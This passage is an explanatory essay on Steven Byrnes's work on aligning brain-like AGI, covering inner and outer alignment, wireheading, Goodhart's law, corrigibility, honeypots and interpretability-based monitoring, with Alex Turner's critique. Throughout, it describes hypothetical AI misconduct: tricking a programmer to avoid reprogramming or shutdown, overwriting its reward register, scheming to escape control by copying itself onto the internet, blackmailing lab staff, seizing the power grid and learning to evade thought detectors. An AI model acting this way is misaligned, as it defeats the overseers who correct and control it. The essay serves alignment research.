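His example is a proposal called AI Safety via Debate, in which two copies of an AGI argue opposite sides of a question. A program can easily award +1 for winning, whereas nobody can write a reward for "telling me the right answer" when they don't know the answer. Supporters hope that the side with the truth will tend to win and that the copies will keep each other in check. Byrnes doubts the second part, because one copy might hack the other, or both might hack the judge. Inner misalignment could also defeat the scheme.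 Copies that earn rewards for winning may want something else entirely, and if they want the same thing, they have a reason to cooperate.

People could keep refining the reward with their own feedback, but their time is expensive and they can't always tell whether the AGI did the right thing, let alone why it did it. Another approach, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, has the AI work out a person's goals by watching and interacting with them. Byrnes says this describes what designers would like to happen but doesn't give them a reward function. An AGI whose world-model starts out empty would first need a way to identify the person and their goals.

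The other outer problem comes from rewards that designers include on purpose to make the AGI more capable. Byrnes thinks a learning system may need an innate curiosity drive to become an AGI at all. But an AGI curious enough about the digits of π might cover the Earth in supercomputers to calculate more of them. He expects that programmers could switch curiosity off once the system was intelligent enough, and that doing so would eventually improve its performance. He therefore now considers the problem less serious than others for which he has no plan. In the current version of the post, he notes that programmers may have to find the right time to switch it off by trial and error, using AGIs that might be trying to deceive them.

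### Inner failures

Any history of rewards is consistent with many value functions. Suppose an AGI has lied several times and the programmer has caught it every time. "Lying is bad" and "getting caught lying is bad" both fit that history perfectly, and they differ only for a lie that nobody would discover. Liking reward for its own sake, which leads to wireheading, also always fits.

Byrnes groups two kinds of ambiguity here. In one, the candidate goals differ over options absent from training. For example, two versions of "be helpful" might match on every ordinary request but differ on brainwashing. In the other, the candidate goals refer to different steps in the causal chain that produces the reward, such as a person pressing a button and the button going down. Training can't separate these if the steps always occur together, but an AGI might later find a way to press the button itself.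 Greater intelligence makes both kinds worse because an intelligent system keeps having ideas unlike anything it has received rewards for, and the value function can only score them by their resemblance to older thoughts.

Credit assignment can also attach value to the wrong concept. If Tessa punches someone who mistakes her for her identical twin Jessa, the victim will flinch when Jessa walks in. Sometimes the world-model doesn't contain the right concept. Early in training it has no concepts, and later it may still lack one that corresponds to what the reward function measures.

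A third kind of failure can happen after the AGI has learned the right goal. In an ontological crisis, an agent revises its world-model and finds that its old goal no longer has a clear meaning, as when someone who wants to get into heaven concludes that it doesn't exist. An AGI might want to do what its programmer wants, thinking of the programmer as a single rational agent, and then learn that people have contradictory desires that depend on context. Byrnes doesn't know what it would want after that. He also worries that nobody could predict when such a crisis would come. For example, an AGI that had been helpful for seven years might read a philosophy book, decide that everything is conscious, and stop valuing human lives more than rocks.

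The 2021 list also included conflict between desires, which isn't a separate entry in the 2022 list. Byrnes likes candy and also likes being healthy. When he isn't hungry, the desire to be healthy can be stronger, and he throws out the candy so that he can't eat it later. Similarly, designers might intend an AGI to balance several motives, but one of them might suppress the rest.

Finally, an AGI may interfere with its own learning. Byrnes distinguishes between wanting to obey the law and wanting to have that desire. By default he expects the first to produce the second, because an agent that wants to obey the law can see that continuing to want this will lead it to obey. But people often have desires they would rather not have, and an AGI with such desires might try to change its own motives. In 2022 Byrnes explained the human cases as a conflict between a process and its result, such as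 finding skateboarding practice boring but wanting to be good enough to impress a high-school crush. In the current text, he says these cases almost always involve pride or shame about how other people see us. If that is right, an AGI without social drives might have less of this problem.

The AGI could still have a reason to protect its goals from further training. Its value function starts out random, so it has to change a great deal before it works well. At first the AGI is too incompetent to resist these changes. Later, designers need it to be corrigible, which means wanting people to remain able to correct it and turn it off. Byrnes calls the transition between these two stages a "terrifying handoff".

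### When the cortex outgrows its steering

A commenter on *Inner alignment in the brain* had raised this problem in 2020, arguing that a cortex much stronger than the subcortex could probably deceive or get around it, either to get more reward or to avoid having its goals updated. A design that works at human proportions might therefore fail when engineers enlarge only the part that learns.

Byrnes agreed completely. He said that without careful effort, an AGI would lock in whatever values it happened to have when it became clever enough to undermine its steering. He suggested two approaches that might prevent this. The steering part needn't be simple, and could include many copies of less powerful but faster AIs, with tools for reading the stronger AI's thoughts. Alternatively, designers could make the AGI corrigible from the start, so that it wouldn't want to undermine the steering. He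 wasn't confident in either approach, and thought an ontological crisis might destroy corrigibility at some unpredictable later time.

The second hope depended on an argument that corrigibility is a "broad basin of attraction", meaning that a roughly corrigible AGI would help people make it more corrigible. By March 2021 Byrnes no longer accepted this argument, and he also thought that designers might fail to make an AGI even roughly corrigible. Suppose a programmer who cares about climate change tries to build an AGI that does whatever the programmer wants. The AGI should want to solve climate change only because the programmer wants it to. If training makes it want this for its own sake, it has a reason to resist if the programmer's goals change.

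### Why small errors matter

Byrnes gives two reasons to expect an AGI with slightly wrong goals to behave more than slightly wrongly, which makes these failures more alarming. Both reasons apply whether the error is in outer or inner alignment.

In Byrnes's version of Goodhart's law, optimizing a measure of what you want produces plenty of whatever the measure captures, at the expense of everything else. He tells the story of a Soviet factory that earned bonuses for the number of shoes it made from a limited supply of leather, so it made huge numbers of tiny ones. An AI that learned to play Tetris avoided losing by pausing the game forever. Making an AGI clever enough to understand what people meant doesn't solve the problem, because it can understand a goal without adopting it. A reward button that a person presses whenever the AGI does as intended doesn't solve it either, since the AGI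 might torture the person until they press it.

In 2022 Byrnes felt no need to defend the idea that AIs behave this way, but in January 2026 he added a reply to readers who thought chatbots had made the idea obsolete. A coding agent asked to remove memory leaks from a file usually won't delete the whole file. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes attributes this to imitation of human text. He expects the old failures to return in brain-like AGI because its desires would come from a reward function written in code rather than in natural language.

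The second reason is instrumental convergence, meaning that very different goals call for many of the same intermediate steps. An AGI that wants to cure cancer can do more toward that goal with money and influence, and can do nothing if its programmer shuts it down or gives it another goal. So when it sees the programmer open a laptop, the thought "I will let her reprogram me" scores badly and "I will trick her" scores well. In 2022 Byrnes cited a proof by Alex Turner that this tendency exists in a certain set of environments. The current version omits the citation and traces the tendency more specifically to preferences about the future, especially the distant future. People have a mixture of such preferences and others, and Byrnes thinks a brain-like AGI could too, although nobody has worked out how. He rejects removing these preferences altogether, because the AGI would accomplish little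 and a less cautious company would build one that had them.

Together, the two reasons explain why Byrnes takes little comfort from the success of reinforcement learning so far. Researchers often run into Goodhart's law, and they deal with it by watching what the agent does, switching it off, changing the reward or the training environment, and trying again. In the boat-racing game Coast Runners, an agent collected points by spinning in circles while on fire, and a programmer could respond by adding waypoints to the reward. This works as long as the agent can't anticipate the repair. An AGI that plans well would treat the repair as an obstacle and might hide its intentions until it could no longer be stopped, much as people planning a coup tend to wait until they are fairly sure it will succeed. Byrnes therefore expects increasingly impressive and profitable demonstrations to continue for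 quite a while without any progress on alignment, followed by a sudden loss of control.

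## Where the division into inner and outer breaks down

By Byrnes's definitions, an AGI tries to do what its designer intended if its reward function is right and its value function predicts reward accurately. But the reward is a number in a computer, and a capable AGI might find a way to change it. AI researchers call this wireheading, after experiments in which rats could press a lever to send current through a wire in their brains. A rat might press the lever for 24 hours without eating, drinking or resting, until it collapsed.

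### The wireheading dilemma

Byrnes describes a dilemma in *The technical alignment problem*. If the Thought Assessors become perfectly accurate at predicting reward, a plan to hack into the Steering Subsystem and set the reward to infinity will look irresistible, and the AGI will carry it out. If they don't become perfectly accurate, the AGI is inner-misaligned by definition.

In the example of the invented AGI that writes reports, the value function scored honesty at 5 and lying at −2 after the programmer caught the AGI's new kind of lie. Suppose the AGI now considers overwriting the register that holds its reward. This would yield a reward of 1,000, but the value function estimates −5 because the plan resembles others that went badly. The AGI therefore writes an honest report, but only because its value function underestimates the reward for overwriting the register by 1,005.

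Now suppose the AGI overwrites the register once anyway, perhaps while experimenting. With the same learning rate of 0.5, the guess becomes

−5 + 0.5 × (1,000 − (−5)) = 497.5.

The error has halved, so inner alignment has improved. But the same rule that taught the AGI to stop lying has also taught it to value overwriting its reward register almost 500 points more than writing honest reports.

Byrnes judges each update by whether it moves the value function closer to the designer's intentions. He accepts that the wireheading update increases inner alignment but says he doesn't want it. His standard is surely right, but the learning algorithm can't apply it, because it has only the gap between a guess and a reward, and the designer's intentions don't appear in either number.

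An agent can also make its reward and values agree by changing the reward. In *Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes gives the example of an alcoholic who takes disulfiram, a drug that makes drinking unpleasant. The person has edited an innate reward to match a learned preference. That may be good for the person, but a programmer would not want an AGI to achieve inner alignment this way.

One possible solution is to have the AGI judge imagined futures by its present standards instead of predicting what the register will read. Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, has described agents that work this way. They have no reason to tamper with their standards, because the tampering achieves nothing by those standards. Byrnes thinks a brain-like AGI is already closer to this kind of agent than to a reward maximizer, since it scores plans with its current value function. But credit assignment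 keeps revising that function to match the rewards the AGI receives, so the protection may not last.

### Weak and strong drives

Byrnes distinguishes a weak wireheading drive, a desire for more reward all else being equal, from a strong one, a willingness to do anything to get reward. He compares the weak drive to the ordinary human desire to feel good, which nearly everyone has while also caring about other things.

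He expects an AGI to be similar by default. It can want reward only if its world-model contains a concept of reward and credit assignment has attached positive valence to that concept. Preventing this altogether would be hard, although he vaguely imagines finding the concept in the world-model and disconnecting it from the Thought Assessors. He considers a strong drive for reward trivial to avoid, because credit assignment only needs to make the AGI like something else at least once.

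That argument shows that the AGI will have other desires, but not that they will outweigh its desire to overwrite the register. An AGI that scores honesty at 5 and overwriting the register at 497.5 cares about honesty but will still do the overwriting.

Byrnes's better reason for expecting restraint is that knowing about a reward differs from having received it. He has never taken cocaine, and although he is confident that it would produce intense feelings, the thought of taking it leaves him mostly unmoved. This is because Thought Assessors learn far more from experience than from reading neuroscience papers. Similarly, an AGI could know that overwriting the register would yield a reward of 1,000 and still not do it, because its choice would depend on its value function, which could still estimate the reward at −5.

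Wireheading would be dangerous as well as unhelpful, because an AGI would plan for it beforehand. It would foresee that people would shut it down and fix the flaw, so it might first take control of the power grid or build another AI to guard it.

### The 2020 remark about hedonism

Byrnes had noticed part of this problem in *Mesa-Optimizers vs “Steered Optimizers”*. The 2019 paper described "corrigible alignment", in which a mesa-optimizer forms a model of the base objective and adopts that objective, whatever it is, as its own. In a person, this would mean wanting whatever the subcortex rewards, and the closest thing Byrnes could think of was hedonism. Such a system would solve the inner problem but make the outer one much worse, because it would want to game its reward signals. He thought a specific aversion to self-modification might help, but doubted this was a good place to start.

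Thomas Kwa, a commenter, objected that a goal pointing outside the system could point to several things. A model trained by gradient descent might adopt the goals of the training process, of the people who train it, or even of evolution, which produced those people. The comparison with hedonism assumes that the goal points to whatever lies immediately behind the reward. Byrnes replied that discussing steered optimizers directly would be more productive than arguing about the best analogy.

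Kwa's objection seems right, and Byrnes's own preference in the 2020 post is consistent with it. He wanted an AGI motivated by "the intentions of the programmer", which the reward function is meant to express. He hoped this motive would deal with the inner and outer problems at once, but had no method for instilling it.

### When thoughts earn rewards

In April 2025 Byrnes described a second limit of his division. The division assumes what he calls behaviorist rewards, which depend only on visible behavior and the state of the world, as when a program earns points for winning at chess or balancing a pole. He thinks many human rewards also depend on thoughts. For example, someone who realizes that a confusing remark an hour ago was a compliment feels good immediately, although only their thoughts have changed.

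Byrnes uses spiders to explain how this might work. An innate circuit can detect a big spider in view, but not one that a person merely believes is nearby. If only the sight of a spider felt bad, people could solve the problem by closing their eyes, and they would eventually learn that hidden spiders are fine. He proposes that some learned predictors feed into the reward function, so that believing a spider is nearby also feels bad.

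A reward function with a learned component puts learned parts on both sides of the line between reward and value. For example, the report-writing AGI might incur a penalty whenever a learned detector finds an intention to deceive, and the detector might miss an unusual one. This sounds like an outer failure because the AGI didn't get the penalty the programmer wanted. It also sounds like an inner failure because a trained component generalized badly, even though the value function may have predicted the reward perfectly. Byrnes writes in *Reward Function Design* that in such cases the distinction "stops being such a useful abstraction".

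Byrnes wants rewards of this kind because he thinks the alternative is hopeless. In *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), he argues that a penalty for lying is in practice a penalty for getting caught lying. No overseer catches everything, so the AGI sometimes breaks a rule and benefits. "Follow the rules unless you can get away with it" then predicts reward better than "follow the rules". Eventually the AGI schemes, meaning it pretends to cooperate while looking for chances to escape control or do something terrible.

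Byrnes's main example is an AGI that would secretly send a copy of itself onto the internet if it could. An escaped copy would be useful for almost anything the original wanted. It could buy computing power to help win video games, hire ghostwriters for a scientific paper, or blackmail laboratory staff into setting the reward to its maximum. Byrnes admits that this argument isn't conclusive, since training often fails to find the most rewarding strategy.

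The obvious countermeasure is a honeypot, a fake opportunity to misbehave that lets overseers catch and punish the AGI. Byrnes compares this to punishing a prisoner for several failed escapes. If the guards later die in a riot and the front door is open, the prisoner won't wait for the police, because he has learned only which escapes fail. This is a good reason to doubt that honeypots remove an existing desire. But the prisoner wanted freedom before he was first punished, whereas an AGI's desires start out random and form during training. The comparison therefore holds only if the AGI has already benefited from some violations.

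Another hope is that training favors the simpler rule. Byrnes answers that existing game-playing systems can learn to avoid Pac-Man's ghosts except when they turn blue, so an AGI could learn an exception about getting caught. He grants that AI assistants that help with monitoring might stop an AGI from sliding from small deceptions into large ones, and after discussion with a commenter he gave that slide less weight in his argument. But he still thinks imperfect monitoring would train an AGI to want to avoid detection.

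The argument is more convincing about small violations than about coups. Byrnes clearly explains how an AGI could learn to value undetected cheating, but he offers no experiment showing how far that lesson would spread. He also concedes that he hasn't fully explained why rewards for thoughts would do better. When a commenter asked whether the same argument applied to any imperfect version of those rewards, he agreed that it applied to at least some. Curiosity already depends on what an agent is thinking, and he believes it makes AGI more dangerous.

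His hope rests on human compassion, which can make people care about others they will never meet. In his later *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he considers three ways an AGI modeled on such instincts could fail. It might care about the wrong beings. Its honesty and helpfulness might depend on a balance of power that wouldn't exist between people and a superintelligence. Or its desires about future outcomes might eventually overwhelm those virtues.

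### Does reading thoughts teach concealment?

Rewarding an AI for its thoughts requires a way to read them. This means using interpretability, the study of what the numbers inside a trained network represent. Many safety researchers think developers shouldn't train on such readings. Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that when a detector finds bad thoughts, penalizing them partly improves the AI's thoughts and partly makes bad ones harder to detect. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz calls training on interpretability "the most forbidden technique" because it destroys the evidence overseers need most.

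Byrnes accepts this objection for language models, but not for every possible AI. In *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026), he argues that a brain-like system could avoid the most direct version of the problem because it stores beliefs and desires separately. The world-model learns by predicting what will happen, while reward updates the value function. A detector could therefore read the world-model and influence the reward, and the reward would not directly change the concepts the detector reads. In a language model, training can change the same weights that produce the thoughts being inspected.

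A week later Byrnes added that he had oversimplified. Suppose the AGI can already think of two deceptive plans, one that sets off the detector and one that doesn't. If it happens to try the undetected plan and benefits, it will try it more often. It could also learn to evade the detector gradually, through plans that are each a little harder to detect than the last. The reward wouldn't directly create the undetected plan, but a capable planner might well come up with it while pursuing something else. Byrnes says that even human instincts aren't very robust against such evasion, and he calls the approach only "not-obviously-doomed".

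Interpretability also interests Byrnes because it could connect a designer's intentions directly to an AGI's goals. Normally the designer has to translate an intention into a reward function and then hope that the learned value function matches the intention. A designer who could find the concept of human flourishing in the AGI's world-model could manually attach a strongly positive valence to it. This would bypass the reward function, so the designer wouldn't need separate solutions to the outer and inner problems.

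The Thought Assessors already provide a crude version of this, since they give the Steering Subsystem predictions about a thought, such as whether it will lead to eating. But relying on them to detect bad plans brings back the inner alignment problem, because a prediction that a plan won't violate human norms is only as reliable as the training that produced it.

### When to stop changing desires

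If further learning can turn an honest AGI into a wireheader, perhaps designers should stop the learning in time, an option Byrnes examines in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025). The AGI must keep learning facts, but designers could limit updates to its value function. Too many updates ("over-sculpting") lead it to exploit flaws in the reward function, while too few ("under-sculpting") leave it with desires that generalize badly.

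Byrnes calls this view "complementary" to the division into inner and outer. In this view, goal misgeneralization happens when designers fail to update the AGI's desires, and specification gaming happens when updates make those desires worse. The view also adds an element of time. The report-writing AGI needs the update that lowers the value it places on lying from 6 to −2, but not the one that raises the value it places on overwriting from −5 to 497.5.

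A fixed stopping time probably wouldn't achieve this. It would work if an AGI learned the intended goal first and the loopholes later, but Byrnes expects the reverse in some cases. "Don't get caught misleading people" is closely tied to people's visible annoyance, so an AGI might learn it before "don't mislead people". Stopping early would then preserve the wrong desire. A commenter pointed out that although the two names suggest a safe middle, an AGI could have both problems at once.

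Byrnes therefore looks for ways to block only some updates, and thinks human compassion may use one. In his account, a learned detector for other people keeps working when nobody is physically present, but it learns only when someone is. People can therefore feel bad about harming someone far away without gradually learning that distant harm has no consequences for themselves. His test case is a button that would vaporize a planet of peaceful aliens, whom he could never meet, in exchange for a small bubble tea for his spouse. He wouldn't press it, because thinking about the aliens' suffering is itself unpleasant.

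Even if designers give an AGI a good desire, such as a desire for human flourishing, and protect it from change, the AGI must still work out what that desire means in unfamiliar situations. People judge whether a strange new future counts as flourishing partly by consulting their own moral reactions. An AGI without those reactions has only learned associations, which may conflict. Byrnes thinks it could make blatant mistakes, though he admits he has no crisp argument for this. A commenter replied that language models already reason well about fairly unfamiliar moral cases, and that much of morality comes from culture rather than instinct. Byrnes answered the first point by saying that fiction and online discussion have covered many strange futures, so those cases are less new to the models than they seem.

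### Turner's case for dropping the division

Alex Turner, whose proof about instrumental convergence Byrnes cited in 2022, thinks the division makes alignment harder than it needs to be. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022), he criticizes the strategy of capturing what people want in an objective, training an AI on it, and making the AI care only about optimizing it. The objective would have to remain safe while a very intelligent system searched for its flaws. Turner thinks finding such an objective is unnecessary and harder than solving alignment as a whole.

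His alternative rests on his argument in *Reward is not the optimization target*, also from 2022, that reward strengthens whatever thinking led to it, and that an agent need not come to want reward itself. A circuit that rewards sugar, for example, might leave one person wanting lollipops and another wanting chocolate, depending on what each ate as a child. On this view, a reward function is like a sculptor's chisel, which doesn't have to look like the statue. Designers should ask which values their training will produce, and an imperfect reward might produce good ones.

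The report-writing AGI fits Turner's case well. When it scores honesty at 5 and overwriting at −5, it wants what the programmer wants. Byrnes's definition counts the −5 as an inner failure because it is inaccurate, but with an accurate score the AGI would no longer want what the programmer wants.

Byrnes agrees with much of this. When a reader of his series concluded that designers don't want "perfect inner alignment", he replied that Turner had made a similar point. He also agrees that reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily produce an agent that wants reward, and gives his own lack of interest in cocaine as an example. He still calls the division "an excellent starting point" for finding problems, as long as nobody assumes each half needs its own solution.

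The more important disagreement is about what happens as an AGI keeps learning. The value function in Byrnes's AGI is trained to reduce its errors in predicting reward, so he expects flaws in the reward function to keep influencing the AGI's desires. He writes, "The river wants to flow into the sea." Turner has suggested that an AI with good early values could become reflective enough to protect them from drift. Byrnes accepts that this is possible, and compares it to his own decision never to smoke. But the values an AGI locked in might depend on the order of its experiences, or even on the random numbers it started with.

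Byrnes is therefore somewhat pessimistic about Turner's approach of choosing a reward function and training environment and hoping that the right adult goal emerges. He takes human upbringing as evidence that this can work but isn't reliable enough, since many adults try to take care of their children and many others don't. He would rather replace or supplement the reward function with interpretability, or give an AGI broadly good social instincts and trust its judgment, as people do with the next generation.
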